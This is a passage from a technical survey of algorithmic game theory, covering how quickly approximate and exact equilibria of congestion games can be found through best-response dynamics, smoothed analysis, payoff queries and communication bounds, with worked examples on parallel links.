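Suppose player $i$ moves from $s_i$ to $t$, and let $c_i$ and $c_i'$ be the player's costs before and after the move. Let $c_j$ be the current cost of any other player $j$.

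1. Player $j$ could have switched to $t$ instead, because the game is symmetric. This would have cost at most $\alpha c_i'$. On a resource that $i$ was already using, $j$ would be one user more than $i$ has to face, which costs at most $\alpha$ times as much. On the other resources in $t$, $j$ would pay no more than $i$ does.
2. Player $i$ moved because no one could save a larger fraction, so $c_i'/c_i \le \alpha c_i'/c_j$. Hence $c_j \le \alpha c_i$, and nobody's cost is more than $\alpha$ times the mover's.
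3. The potential is at most the sum of all players' costs, which is now at most $n \alpha c_i$. So the mover's cost is at least $\Phi/(\alpha n)$.
4. The move lowers the mover's cost, and therefore the potential, by more than $\varepsilon c_i$. This is at least a fraction $\varepsilon/(\alpha n)$ of the potential.

If the costs are whole numbers and no player's cost ever exceeds $C$, the potential starts at no more than $nC$, and play must stop after at most

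$$\frac{n \alpha}{\varepsilon} \ln(nC)$$

moves (rounded up). The size of the costs now enters only through a logarithm. With 100 players, costs of up to $10^{20}$, $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about 101,000 moves. One more digit in the costs adds about 4,600 moves, whereas it multiplies the bound $nmD$ by ten.

The bounded-jump condition is mild. Polynomials of degree $d$ with non-negative coefficients satisfy it with $\alpha = 2^d$, and even a cost that doubles with every user satisfies it with $\alpha = 2$. It does exclude resources that have zero cost for one user and a high cost for two. Without it, the theorem would cover every congestion game, because adding one such resource per player makes any game symmetric. Chien and Sinclair interpret the condition as a stronger kind of symmetry, in which no player can lock others out of a resource by occupying it. They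 also show that the number of moves stays polynomial if a fixed number of resources break the condition.

The rule about who moves matters much less. The same bound holds if the next mover is the player with the largest absolute saving, or the one with the highest cost among those who can move. Players may even move in an arbitrary order, chosen by an adversary, provided that everyone gets a chance to move within every $T$ steps. The bound is then

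$$\frac{n(\alpha + 1)}{\varepsilon(1 - \varepsilon)} \ln(nC) \cdot T$$

steps. The proof follows the player with the highest cost until that player's turn comes. If the player can then save more than a fraction $\varepsilon$, the potential falls by a good proportion. If not, copying anyone else's strategy would not help either, so nobody's cost is very small by comparison, and any move that someone else makes lowers the potential noticeably. The player's cost may also have dropped while they waited. But it drops only when others leave resources that the player is using, and each such departure lowers the potential too.

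Players can also have different tolerances. Chien and Sinclair show that the number of times at which some player with tolerance $\varepsilon$ or more wants to move is bounded much as before, however small the other tolerances are. Less tolerant players therefore can't force a tolerant one to move often, but they can make it wait. In one of their games, $n$ players who respond to any saving at all take exponentially many moves to settle, and the last, tolerant player has no reason to move until they do.

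Finding an exact equilibrium in these games is still PLS-complete, even when they are symmetric and $\alpha = 2$, and play can take exponentially many moves to reach one. Approximate play in the same games stops after a number of moves proportional to $n/\varepsilon$. This contrast is weaker than it looks because the hardness proof makes the jumps small by adding a constant to every cost, as in the triangle above. Chien and Sinclair warn that the approximate equilibria of the new game may have little to do with those of the old one.

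### A nearly minimal potential is not enough

One could instead look for a profile whose potential is close to a local minimum, without considering individual players. Orlin, Punnen and Schulz showed in 2004 how to do this in polynomial time for a wide range of local search problems. The resulting profile need not be an approximate equilibrium, though.

Suppose one player has a single strategy that costs 1,000, and a second player can choose between a resource that costs 10 and one that costs 1. If the second player takes the expensive resource, the potential is 1,010, and its minimum is 1,001. No move can lower the potential by even 1 percent, yet the second player can cut their cost by a factor of 10. The potential mostly reflects players with high costs, but an approximate equilibrium must also satisfy players with low costs.

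### Why no constant factor helps in general

Skopalik and Vöcking proved in 2008 that finding a $\rho$-approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete for every $\rho > 1$ that can be computed in polynomial time. Finding an equilibrium to within a factor of a million is therefore as hard, in the worst case, as finding an exact one. *The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium in congestion games with negative delays* (2011) states that the theorem holds even if all costs are positive. Skopalik and Vöcking also constructed games with bounded jumps in which every sequence of approximate moves from a certain starting state is exponentially long. These games are not symmetric, so Chien and Sinclair's theorem needs its symmetry assumption.

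The original proof is long. Scheder and Tantow (2025), in *Lexicographic PLS-complete problems*, found a much shorter one that starts from logical formulas. A formula is a list of weighted clauses such as "$x$ or not $y$", and local search changes one variable at a time to raise the total weight of the satisfied clauses. The congestion game has one player per variable and one resource per clause. The player for $x$ chooses true or false, and uses the resource of each clause that contains $x$ but is not satisfied by this choice. If all the players of a clause use its resource, the clause is violated and the resource's cost to each of them is the clause's weight. With fewer users, the cost is zero.

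With ordinary weights, this works only for exact equilibria. Scheder and Tantow give the clauses "$x$" and "not $x$" weight 2 each, "$x$ or $y$" weight 1, and "not $y$" weight 8. If both variables are false, player $x$ has cost 2 + 1 = 3, and switching would lower it to 2. The switch would increase the total weight of satisfied clauses, but it cuts the player's cost by a factor of only 1.5, so a player who ignores improvements by factors below 2 would not switch.

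The remedy is to give the clauses the weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each weight exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones, so whether a change improves the formula depends only on the heaviest clause that it affects. The weights can then grow even faster without altering which changes are improvements, and the proof sets the weight of clause $j$ to $(1 + \rho)^j$. Suppose a change of $x$ is an improvement, and clause $j$ is the heaviest one it affects:

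- Before the change, clause $j$ is violated, so the player pays at least $(1+\rho)^j$.
- After the change, the player pays at most the sum of all the lighter weights, which is $\frac{(1+\rho)^j - 1}{\rho}$.

Each improving move in this game cuts the player's cost by more than a factor of $\rho$. With $\rho = 2$, for instance, the weights are 1, 3, 9 and 27, and satisfying the heaviest clause while violating the other three lowers the cost from 27 to 13. Ignoring smaller savings therefore doesn't change which moves players make, so a $\rho$-approximate equilibrium is a local optimum of the formula.

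The remaining step, which is the paper's main technical work, is to show that the formula problem is still hard with such special weights. It is PLS-complete for clauses with four variables. For clauses with two variables it is easy, and one can even find the best assignment overall by going through the clauses from heaviest to lightest and keeping each one that can be satisfied together with those already kept.

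In the games this proof constructs, each player has two strategies and each resource has at most four users, whereas in earlier proofs the number of strategies grew with the size of the game. The costs can be polynomials with positive coefficients, but the proof only works if their degree is at least $5m \ln(1 + \rho)$ for $m$ clauses, which is about 550 for 100 clauses and $\rho = 2$. It therefore does not rule out an efficient algorithm when the degree is small.

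### Settling the players with high costs first

Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games*, gave an efficient algorithm for finding approximate equilibria in all congestion games, symmetric or not, whose costs are polynomials of a fixed degree with non-negative coefficients. For linear costs, it finds an equilibrium that is approximate to within a factor slightly above 2.

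Without symmetry, players may have costs on very different scales, and a player with a small cost can move many times while the potential hardly changes. The algorithm therefore deals with one scale at a time. For linear costs it works as follows, where $\psi > 0$ is a constant that controls the accuracy:

1. Compute what each player would pay on their cheapest strategy if nobody else were playing. This is the player's optimistic cost. Start everyone on that strategy.
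2. Sort the players into groups by optimistic cost, highest first. The upper limit of each group is $4n^{2\psi + 2}$ times the upper limit of the next.
3. In the first phase, only groups 1 and 2 may move, always by best responses. Players in group 1 move only if they can cut their cost by more than a factor $p$, which is slightly above 2. Players in group 2 move whenever they can cut theirs by more than $q = 1 + n^{-\psi}$, which is barely above 1.
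4. When nobody in the two groups has such a move, freeze group 1 for good. In the second phase, group 2 uses the strict threshold $p$ and group 3 the lenient threshold $q$. Continue in this way down the list.

Each phase is short for much the same reason as in Chien and Sinclair's proof. The players who move all have costs on roughly the same scale, so each move reduces the potential by a reasonable fraction.

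The harder question is whether the frozen players remain content while the others move. This is what the two thresholds are for. Consider the players in group 2 who move in the second phase, and let $\Phi$ be the potential of the game among them, with everyone else fixed. At the end of the first phase none of them could cut their cost by more than $q$. For linear costs, Caragiannis and colleagues show that the potential of such a profile is at most

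$$\frac{2q}{2 - q}$$

times the lowest possible, which is about twice the lowest when $q$ is close to 1. Now suppose these players do move in the second phase. A player whose last move ends at cost $c$ came from a cost above $pc$, so that move lowered the potential by at least $(p - 1)c$. The final potential is at most the sum of these last costs, so

$$\Phi_{\text{start}} - \Phi_{\text{end}} \ge (p - 1)\,\Phi_{\text{end}}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \Phi_{\text{end}} \le \Phi_{\text{start}} / p$$

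But $p$ is chosen to be slightly larger than $2q/(2-q)$, so the final potential would be lower than the lowest possible one.

This contradiction does not account for the moves of group 3, whose costs are tiny by comparison. With those moves included, players in group 2 can still move in the second phase, but only if the potential involved is at most $1/(2n^\psi)$ of the group's upper limit. Such moves hardly affect the players in group 1. The same holds in later phases, and together the disturbances raise a frozen player's factor from $p$ to at most $p(1 + 4n^{-\psi})$.

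With 100 players and $\psi = 1$, the thresholds are $q = 1.01$ and $p \approx 2.08$, and the final factor is about 2.17. The proof bounds the number of moves by a constant times $n^{5\psi + 6}$, which here is $n^{11} = 10^{22}$. This bound is polynomial in $n$ and independent of the number of resources and strategies, but it isn't a useful estimate of the running time. Decreasing $\psi$ lowers the bound but worsens the factor.

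For polynomial costs of degree $d$, the factor is $d^{O(d)}$, a power of $d$ whose exponent grows in proportion to $d$. This is much larger than the factor for linear costs because the potential of an approximate equilibrium can be a much larger multiple of the minimum potential.

The condition on the coefficients is essential. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that if linear costs may have a negative constant term, finding a $\rho$-approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete for every $\rho$, even when no player's cost is ever negative and at most two players can use each resource. The resources in the max-cut game have such costs, since they cost 0 for one user and $w$ for two, which is the linear function $wk - w$.

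They left open whether a factor arbitrarily close to 1 is possible in polynomial time for linear costs, and guessed that it isn't. Feldotto and colleagues (2017) and Giannakopoulos, Noarov and Schulz (2022) later gave algorithms for games in which players have different weights, again with factors of $d^{O(d)}$. According to *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (Giannakopoulos, 2024), no better type of guarantee was known at that time for polynomial costs of fixed degree, nor was there any proof that approximation is hard for them.

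### Adding noise to the costs

The hard examples need very precisely tuned costs, such as weights that grow exponentially from clause to clause. Smoothed analysis measures how long an algorithm takes after small random changes to such an example. Spielman and Teng introduced it in 2004 to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice even though it takes exponential time in the worst case.

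In a congestion game with costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an adversary chooses a probability distribution with density at most $\phi$ for each entry of the cost table. The entries are then drawn independently, and running time is measured by the expected number of moves. With $\phi = 1$, every cost is uniformly random. With $\phi = 1{,}000$, the adversary can confine each cost to an interval of width 0.001, and as $\phi$ grows the model approaches the ordinary worst case.

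Giannakopoulos proved that in this model approximate play is fast in every congestion game. Players move only if they can cut their cost by more than a factor $1 + \varepsilon$, and the expected number of moves is at most about

$$\frac{\phi\, n^2 m^3}{\varepsilon}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds for any start and any order of moves, and the game need not be symmetric or have bounded jumps. It doesn't depend on the number of strategies, so it covers networks with exponentially many paths.

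The proof is short. A mover's cost is at least the smallest entry in the table, $c_{\min}$, so each move lowers the potential by at least $\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} c_{\min}$. The potential is at most $nm$, and the number of moves is therefore at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right) \frac{nm}{c_{\min}}$$

Play can be very long only if $c_{\min}$ is very small. The chance that any of the $nm$ random entries lies below $x$ is at most $nm\phi x$, so very long play is correspondingly unlikely. The average of $1/c_{\min}$ can still be infinite, but the number of moves is also at most $(n+1)^m$, because the potential depends only on the loads and falls at every move, so play never meets the same loads twice. With this cap, the average number of moves is polynomial.

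For 100 players, 10 resources, $\phi = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about $8 \times 10^{11}$ moves, compared with $10^{20}$ possible combinations of loads.

Independent noise on every entry has a side effect: a cost that used to rise with load may now fall between two neighbouring loads. Giannakopoulos also treats models that avoid this, and gets a polynomial bound for each:

| Costs | What the noise changes | Expected moves, up to logarithms |
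|---|---|---|
| Any table | Every entry | $\phi n^2 m^3 / \varepsilon$ |
| Step functions with $d$ steps in total | The height of each step | $\phi n m d^2 / \varepsilon$ |
| Polynomials of fixed degree $d$ | The non-zero coefficients | $\phi n^{d+1} m^3 / \varepsilon$ |
| A fixed fee shared equally by the users | The fee | $\phi n m^3 / \varepsilon$ |

The size of the noise is relative to the largest cost in the game. With $\phi = 1{,}000$, a network whose slowest road takes 1,000 minutes gets noise of about a minute on every road, including those that take only a minute. This destroys the structure of a game with costs on many different scales, like the one built from formulas. How reassuring the result is depends on whether real networks have noise of this kind, an empirical question that the theorem doesn't address.

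Exact equilibria need a further restriction. Giannakopoulos, Grosz and Melissourgos (2024), in *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search*, consider games in which a change of strategy never affects more than $B$ resources, counting both those the player leaves and those the player joins. If every player has at most $k$ strategies, ordinary improvement moves reach a pure equilibrium after an expected number of moves of order

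$$n^{B+3} k^2 m^2 \phi$$

The number is polynomial if $B$ is a constant. Again the bound holds for any start and any order.

The restriction comes from how the proof rules out tiny savings. Exact players accept any saving, so the proof has to show that no available move saves a very small amount. The saving from a switch depends only on the loads of the resources that change. For given loads, it is the sum of some random costs minus the sum of others, and the probability that it falls between 0 and $\delta$ is at most $\phi\delta$. There are at most $nk^2$ switches and $n^B$ combinations of loads, so the probability that any of them gives a saving this small is at most $nk^2 \cdot n^B \cdot \phi\delta$. If a switch could change all $m$ resources, there would be exponentially many combinations and the bound would be useless. Approximate players avoid this problem because their savings are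 proportional to their costs, so only the $nm$ entries of the table matter.

Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when $B$ is small. The max-cut game is PLS-complete even if each vertex has at most five edges, in which case a player swaps at most five resources for five others, so $B = 10$. With random perturbations of the costs, play reaches an equilibrium after polynomially many moves on average, though the exponent of $n$ in the bound is 13.

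For networks, Giannakopoulos and colleagues have to limit the paths as well. They assume that each player has at most $A$ paths that could ever be a best response, and that each of these has at most $B$ edges. If $A$ is polynomial in the size of the game and $B$ is constant, best responses stop after polynomially many moves on average. Without noise, finding an equilibrium in these network games is also PLS-complete. The assumption fits drivers who would consider only a few short routes, but not long routes through a large city.

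### Asking players only to avoid their worst strategy

Approximate equilibria relax the limit on how much a player may lose. One can also relax the requirement on how a player's strategy ranks among the alternatives. The weakest requirement of this kind is that nobody plays a worst response, meaning a strategy that costs strictly more than every other strategy the player has. In the eight-player game, each player at (8,0,0) is playing a worst response, since both other links would be cheaper. After two best responses the game reaches (6,2,0), where nobody plays a worst response, because a player on link 1 pays 6 and would also pay 6 on link 2.

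*Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) shows that even finding a profile in which no player plays a worst response is, in general, no easier than finding a pure equilibrium. Both problems are PLS-complete in potential games for any fixed number of strategies per player, two or more.

With two strategies, the result is immediate, because a player who avoids the worse one is playing the better one. Every hard game with two strategies per player, including the max-cut game, is therefore hard in this sense too. With three or more strategies, a player can avoid the worst one without playing the best one, so proving hardness requires a new argument. Giving each player extra copies of the same strategies doesn't work, because a strategy that ties with its copy is never strictly worst.

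The proof instead replaces each player of a two-strategy game with a team whose members all receive that player's payoff. A fixed rule turns the members' choices into one of the two original strategies. Under this rule, whatever the members choose, at least one of them would flip the team's strategy by making any change. If the original player could gain by switching, this member would gain from every alternative, and so is playing a worst response. Profiles without worst responses therefore correspond exactly to pure equilibria of the original game. Ahunbay and colleagues show that such a rule exists by choosing one at random and proving that it has the flipping property with positive probability. Teams of 144 are enough when each member has three strategies.

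The theorem concerns potential games described by a circuit that computes the payoffs. Any such game is formally a congestion game, but it may have more resources than strategy profiles. The theorem therefore does not show that the problem is hard for congestion games in their usual short form when players have three or more strategies.

Finding a profile in which no player plays a worst response is easy in some games where each player's payoff depends on only a few others. If every player interacts with at most three others and has at least 28 strategies, such a profile always exists, and a randomised algorithm finds one in polynomial time. Deciding whether a game of this kind has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete.

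The problem also becomes easy if a few players may be left out. In any game, a player who picks one of ten strategies at random avoids the worst one with a probability of at least 90 percent. If we draw $n + 1$ random profiles, then with a probability of at least one half, at least 90 percent of the players avoid their worst response in one of them. Getting a larger share is NP-hard in general games, which may have no equilibrium. The share that random choice achieves is also the threshold for stronger demands. For example, when each player has ten strategies, random choice can make a tenth of the players best-respond, and guaranteeing any larger share is NP-hard.

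## Payoff queries: what they count and how many are unavoidable

To find a best response, a player has to know the cost of each alternative. The methods so far assumed that the whole cost table was available. Without it, an algorithm has to rely on payoff queries.

Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey a field that works this way. Researchers write a simulator of an auction or a market, run it with each agent following some strategy, and record the payoffs. They use these records to build a model of the game and look for its equilibria. The runs can take a lot of computing time. In one tournament, programs acted as computer manufacturers that bought parts and sold machines over a simulated year. A single run took seven CPU-hours, and consumer demand varied so much that payoffs for the same strategy profile differed widely between runs.

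At that rate, one run for each of the 6,561 profiles of the eight-player game would take more than five years on one processor. Link costs depend only on the loads, which have 45 possible combinations, so 45 runs would be enough, though they would still take 13 days.

Goldberg, in *Learning Game-theoretic Equilibria via Query Protocols*, gives further reasons to count queries. When an algorithm queries people, many questions are a burden, and bidders in an auction may not want to reveal more than they must. Query lower bounds are also often easier to prove than lower bounds on computing time and, unlike the PLS-completeness results, need no unproved assumption.

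The query complexity of a class of games is the smallest number $N$ such that some algorithm can find an equilibrium of every game in the class with at most $N$ payoff queries. The algorithm may choose each query based on earlier answers.

Query complexity ignores computing time, so a problem with low query complexity can still be computationally hard. In a graphical game, each player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and those of at most $d$ neighbours. Fearnley and colleagues learn every payoff in such a game by querying all profiles in which at most $d + 1$ players use anything other than their first strategy. With $k$ strategies per player, this takes fewer than $(nk)^{d+1}$ queries, which is polynomial for fixed $d$. But finding even an approximate equilibrium from the known payoffs is PPAD-complete.

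### Normal queries, under-queries and over-queries

In a symmetric congestion game it doesn't matter which player uses which strategy, so a query only has to state how many players use each one. The answer gives the cost of every strategy in use. Let $Q$ be the number of players that a query places:

- A normal query places all the players, so $Q = n$.
- An under-query has $Q < n$, so some players sit out.
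- An over-query, which Fearnley and colleagues use only on parallel links, has $n < Q \le nm$.

One can run an under-query in practice by asking some drivers to stay at home. An over-query can't be run in practice, since eight players can't fill three links with eight players each, but it simplifies algorithms by giving the costs of all deviations at once. For the eight players at (4,2,2), the over-query (5,3,3) returns 5, 6 and 6, the costs a player would face after joining each link.

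On parallel links, normal queries can replace both of the other kinds. Suppose we want the costs at loads (3,1,1), which use only five of the eight players. The query (6,1,1) puts the three spare players on link 1 and gives the costs of links 2 and 3. The query (3,1,4) puts them on link 3 and gives the cost of link 1. Two normal queries can replace any under-query if there are at least two links.

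An over-query can be split into ordinary queries by going through the links in order and starting a new query whenever the next link's players no longer fit. The over-query (5,3,3) becomes (5,3,0) and (0,0,3), and the spare players in the second query can go on link 1, whose cost is already known. Fearnley and colleagues show that this takes fewer than $1 + 2Q/n$ queries.

### Best-response dynamics as a query algorithm

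A query algorithm that follows the players' moves has to try every alternative for every player at each profile, which takes $n(k-1)$ queries. For the eight players, this is 16 queries at each profile, plus one for the profile itself. The three best responses from (8,0,0) pass through four profiles, so following them takes at most 68 queries.

An algorithm that knows the game is played on parallel links needs far fewer, because players on the same link face the same costs:

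| Query | New costs | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| (8,0,0) | $f_1(8) = 8$ | – |
| (7,1,0) | $f_1(7) = 7$, $f_2(1) = 2$ | – |
| (7,0,1) | $f_3(1) = 4$ | The first player moves to link 2 |
| (6,2,0) | $f_1(6) = 6$, $f_2(2) = 4$ | Links 2 and 3 tie, and the next player takes link 2 |
| (5,3,0) | $f_1(5) = 5$, $f_2(3) = 6$ | The next player moves to link 3 |
| (4,2,2) | $f_1(4) = 4$, $f_3(2) = 5$ | Nobody can improve at (5,2,1) |

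Six queries have found an equilibrium and revealed 10 of the 24 costs.

Researchers who work with simulators mostly use local search of this kind too. Wellman and colleagues describe minimum-regret-first search. For each profile tried so far, it records the largest gain any player could get from a deviation already simulated. It then takes the profile where this number is smallest and simulates another deviation from it. This usually finds and confirms a good profile after trying a small fraction of the profiles, but this is not guaranteed.

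The weakness of following the players is that only one of them moves at a time. Suppose a million players all start on one of two links, and both links have the same cost function, which rises with every user. Best responses then need half a million moves to balance the loads. But an algorithm can jump straight to any loads it likes. For a load $x$ on link 1, it can ask whether

$$f_1(x) \le f_2(n - x + 1)$$

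Suppose $n$ players each choose one of two links, and let $f_i(k)$ be the delay on link $i$ when $k$ players use it, where $f_i$ is nondecreasing. With $x$ players on link 1, none of them gains by moving to link 2 if $f_1(x) \le f_2(n - x + 1)$. As $x$ grows, the left side can't fall and the right side can't rise, so the inequality changes from true to false at most once. Take the largest $x$ from 1 to $n$ for which it holds, or $x = 0$ if there is none. If $x < n$, the inequality fails at $x + 1$, so $f_2(n - x) < f_1(x + 1)$ and nobody on link 2 gains by moving either. If $x = n$, link 2 is empty. The loads $(x, n - x)$ are therefore an equilibrium.

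With a million players, binary search finds this $x$ in 20 tests. Each test needs the costs at two loads that add up to $n + 1$, which takes one over-query or two normal queries. The search can therefore replace half a million moves with 40 normal queries.

Fearnley and colleagues asked how many queries an algorithm can avoid in this way. The answer depends heavily on what information about the game it is given in advance.

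### Games in which almost every profile matters

Without information about a game's structure, an algorithm may have to query every strategy profile. In one version of matching pennies, two players have $k$ strategies each, and the second player pays the first 1 if their choices match and receives 1 if they don't. The only equilibrium is for both to choose uniformly at random. If each payment changes slightly, there is still only one equilibrium, but its probabilities depend on all the payments. With two strategies, for example, raising the payment for heads against heads from 1 to 1.1 lowers both players' probability of heads from 0.5 to $2/4.1 \approx 0.488$. An algorithm that skips even one profile can't determine the exact equilibrium, so it needs all $k^2$ queries.

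Rough answers are much cheaper. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and it is enough that nobody can gain more than one half by switching. (This error is an amount, not a factor as in the approximate equilibria above.) The following algorithm goes back to Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou:

1. Pick any strategy $r$ for player 1 and try it against all $k$ strategies of player 2. Let $c$ be player 2's best response.
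2. Try the other $k - 1$ strategies of player 1 against $c$. Let $r'$ be player 1's best response.
3. Player 2 plays $c$, and player 1 tosses a coin between $r$ and $r'$.

Each player is best-responding with probability at least one half and otherwise loses at most 1, so the expected gain from switching is at most one half. With 100 strategies per player, finding this approximate equilibrium takes 199 queries instead of 10,000. The saving largely disappears when the error has to be small. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) notes that for some constant errors, even randomised algorithms need $k^{2-o(1)}$ queries, where $k$ is the number of strategies per player, so the number of queries grows almost as fast as the $k^2$ needed to query every entry.

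The number of strategy profiles grows exponentially with the number of players, and Babichenko (2013), in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria*, proved that the number of queries needed to find a well-supported approximate equilibrium does too. In such an equilibrium, every strategy that a player uses with positive probability is nearly a best response. The proof hides a path along the edges of an $n$-dimensional cube and builds a game in which every equilibrium of this kind reveals where the path ends. Finding the end takes exponentially many queries, even for a randomised algorithm.

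The constants in this theorem are weak. If players have 3,609 strategies each, the bound is about $2^{n/6}$ queries, but with two strategies it is $2^{n/22170}$, which doubles only with every 22,170 extra players. The theorem shows how the number of queries must grow, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how many a game of realistic size would need.

In *Well-Supported versus Approximate Nash Equilibria*, Chen, Cheng and Tang (2015) extended the result to ordinary approximate equilibria, where only a player's average payoff has to be nearly the best possible. They proved a bound of $2^{\Omega(n/\log n)}$, which Aviad Rubinstein improved to $2^{\Omega(n)}$ a year later. Trying all profiles of a game with two strategies per player takes $2^n$ queries, so only the constant in the exponent can still be improved.

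*The Communication Complexity of Local Search* (Babichenko, Dobzinski and Nisan, 2018) cites a 2009 result by Noam Nisan that finding a pure equilibrium can take exponentially many queries even in a potential game. If each player has two strategies, the profiles are the corners of an $n$-dimensional cube, the potential can assign any numbers to them, and a pure equilibrium is a corner with no neighbour of lower potential.

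The best general method, by David Aldous, samples about $2^{n/2}$ corners at random and follows improvement moves from the lowest one. Only about $2^{n/2}$ corners are likely to be lower still, so the search is likely to end within about that many moves. With 40 players, this takes roughly a million steps instead of checking a trillion profiles. The number is still exponential, and Babichenko, Dobzinski and Nisan's lower bound for local search on the cube shows that no method can do much better.

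Monderer and Shapley's theorem implies that all these potential games are congestion games, though they may need more resources than they have profiles. A congestion game with few resources has a short description, because $nm$ costs determine it completely. Goldberg and Roth showed that for games with short descriptions, a number of queries polynomial in the description length is enough to find a well-supported approximate equilibrium. Babichenko points out that their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

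### When each player knows only their own costs

A query algorithm can try any profile and receives everyone's payoffs. Real players usually know their own costs and see what the others do. Communication complexity counts the bits they would have to send one another to find an equilibrium.

Players can imitate any query algorithm by announcing their own payoffs at each profile it would query, so a game that needs a lot of communication also needs a lot of queries. Communication also limits the speed of uncoupled dynamics, such as best-response dynamics, in which players respond to their own payoffs and the others' past behaviour without knowing the others' payoffs. Babichenko (2019), in *Informational Bounds on Equilibria (a Survey)*, explains that the number of bits needed equals, up to a logarithmic factor, the time that the fastest uncoupled dynamics takes. A lower bound on communication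 therefore gives a lower bound, up to the same factor, on the time that any uncoupled dynamics takes.

Babichenko and colleagues proved such a bound for pure equilibria of potential games. Players can check with little communication whether a game has an exact potential, but finding a pure equilibrium takes exponentially many bits in the number of players. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games*, then showed that allowing mixed equilibria doesn't help enough:

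| Potential games with | Communication needed for any equilibrium | Known to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, $N$ strategies each | At least $N^c$ for some constant $c > 0$ | About $N \log N$ |
| $n$ players, two strategies each | At least $2^{\Omega(\sqrt{n})}$ | $2^{O(n)}$ |

The upper bound for two players comes from having them take turns playing best responses. Neither player ever moves to the same strategy twice, because the other's reply has already brought the potential to its lowest value for that strategy. So there are at most about $2N$ moves, and announcing each one takes about $\log N$ bits.

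Babichenko and Rubinstein's lower bound uses the same idea as their proof that congestion games are CLS-complete, in which two sides choose points close to each other and are drawn towards a local optimum of a smooth function. That game is trivial here, because both sides know the function and could find a local optimum without communicating. The lower bound therefore splits the information about the function between them. Each side reports its share as part of its strategy, and the payoffs reward a truthful report more than any gain from a false one.

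The bounds also hold for congestion games, even if all players know one another's strategies and the cost function of every resource except those that only others can use. But the translation uses many resources. In the two-player case with $N$ strategies each, Babichenko and Rubinstein create one resource for each pair of strategies and one for each single strategy, $N^2 + 2N$ in total. For $N = 100$, that makes 10,200 resources in a game with 10,000 profiles.

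Players in a game with few resources could announce all the costs. Eight players on three links would have to share only 24 numbers. The theorem therefore rules out an uncoupled rule that is fast in every congestion game, but it doesn't rule out fast play on a moderately sized network. It also doesn't explain why play in the max-cut games takes so long, because players there could share all the edge weights with little communication.

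The number of unavoidable queries also depends on the required precision. Babichenko and Rubinstein note that best responses take $O(n/\varepsilon)$ steps to reach a profile where no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$. Their bound for many players therefore concerns equilibria with an exponentially small error.

### A lower bound for parallel links

Parallel links avoid these obstacles, since all players have the same strategies and there are only $nm$ costs. Even so, Fearnley and colleagues give a lower bound of $\log_2 n + m$ normal queries, using two different games.

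In one game, $n$ players each choose one of two links. Link 1 costs 0 for up to $i$ users and 2 for more, while link 2 always costs 1. In every equilibrium, exactly $i$ players use link 1 and the other $n - i$ use link 2. The algorithm knows everything except $i$, so finding an equilibrium means finding $i$.

Suppose an adversary answers the queries and decides where the step is only as the answers require. The adversary keeps track of two loads on link 1: $\ell$, the highest load already known to cost 0, and $u$, the lowest load already known to cost 2. They start at $\ell = 0$ and $u = n$. When a query puts $x$ players on link 1, with $x$ between $\ell$ and $u$, the adversary answers as follows:

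- If $x$ is closer to $\ell$, the cost is 0, and $\ell$ becomes $x$.
- Otherwise the cost is 2, and $u$ becomes $x$.

If $x$ is outside this range, earlier answers already determine the cost. As long as some load lies strictly between $\ell$ and $u$, its cost could still be 0 or 2, and the two cases have different equilibria, so the algorithm can't stop until $u - \ell = 1$. This gap starts at $n$ and no query can shrink it by more than half, so the algorithm needs at least $\log_2 n$ queries.

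With eight players, an algorithm that tries loads of 4, 2 and 1 on link 1 gets the answer 2 each time, and after these three queries it knows that all eight players should use link 2. If it had started with a load of 7, the answer would again have been 2, but the gap would have shrunk only from 8 to 7, and the algorithm would have needed three more queries. Over-queries don't help, because any query puts only one load on link 1 and the cost of link 2 is already known.

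With one player and $m$ links, an equilibrium is a cheapest link. A normal query tries one link. If every link tried so far costs 1, any untried link might cost less, so the algorithm has to try all $m$. A single over-query with one player on each link would reveal all $m$ costs.

Goldberg points out that the bound combines two separate games. Strictly, the two games together imply that the hardest game with at most $n$ players and $m$ links needs at least the larger of $\log_2 n$ and $m$ queries, which is at least half the sum. Neither game alone gives both terms of the sum. Adding players makes the single-player game easier, because one query can then try several links.

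For a million players on ten links, $\log_2 n + m$ is about 30, while the cost table has ten million entries. The block-moving algorithm of Fearnley and colleagues uses at most this bound times a factor that depends only on $m$. Goldberg doubted that anyone could completely remove this dependence on $m$. If that is right, a tight lower bound would require a single game that is hard because of both its players and its links, and nobody appears to have found one since.

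## Finding an equilibrium on parallel links by moving blocks of players

On parallel links, an algorithm can get close to the lower bound of $\log_2 n + m$ queries by moving players in progressively smaller blocks. It starts with all the players on one link as a single block and splits the block in two. It then moves blocks until none can gain by moving, splits them again, and repeats until each block is a single player. Gairing, Lücking and colleagues (2004) gave the method for known costs in *Nash Equilibria in Discrete Routing Games with Convex Latency Functions*, and Fearnley and colleagues turned it into a query algorithm.

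### An equilibrium fills the cheapest places

We can treat each entry of the cost table as a place, so that $f_i(k)$ is the cost of the $k$-th place on link $i$. If link $i$ has load $n_i$, its players fill the first $n_i$ places, and each incurs the cost of the last filled place. A player who joins another link incurs the cost of the first free place there.

At an equilibrium, the last filled place on any link therefore costs no more than the first free place on any other. Costs never fall with load, so the last filled place has the highest cost of the filled places on its link, and the first free place has the lowest cost of the free ones. Hence no filled place costs more than a free one, and the players fill the $n$ lowest-cost places in the table.

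In the eight-player game, the seven lowest-cost places have costs 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4. Two places tie for eighth at a cost of 5, the fifth on link 1 and the second on link 3. The game therefore has exactly two equilibria up to the names of the players, (5,2,1) and (4,2,2). The potential is the sum of the costs of the filled places, so both equilibria have potential 25.

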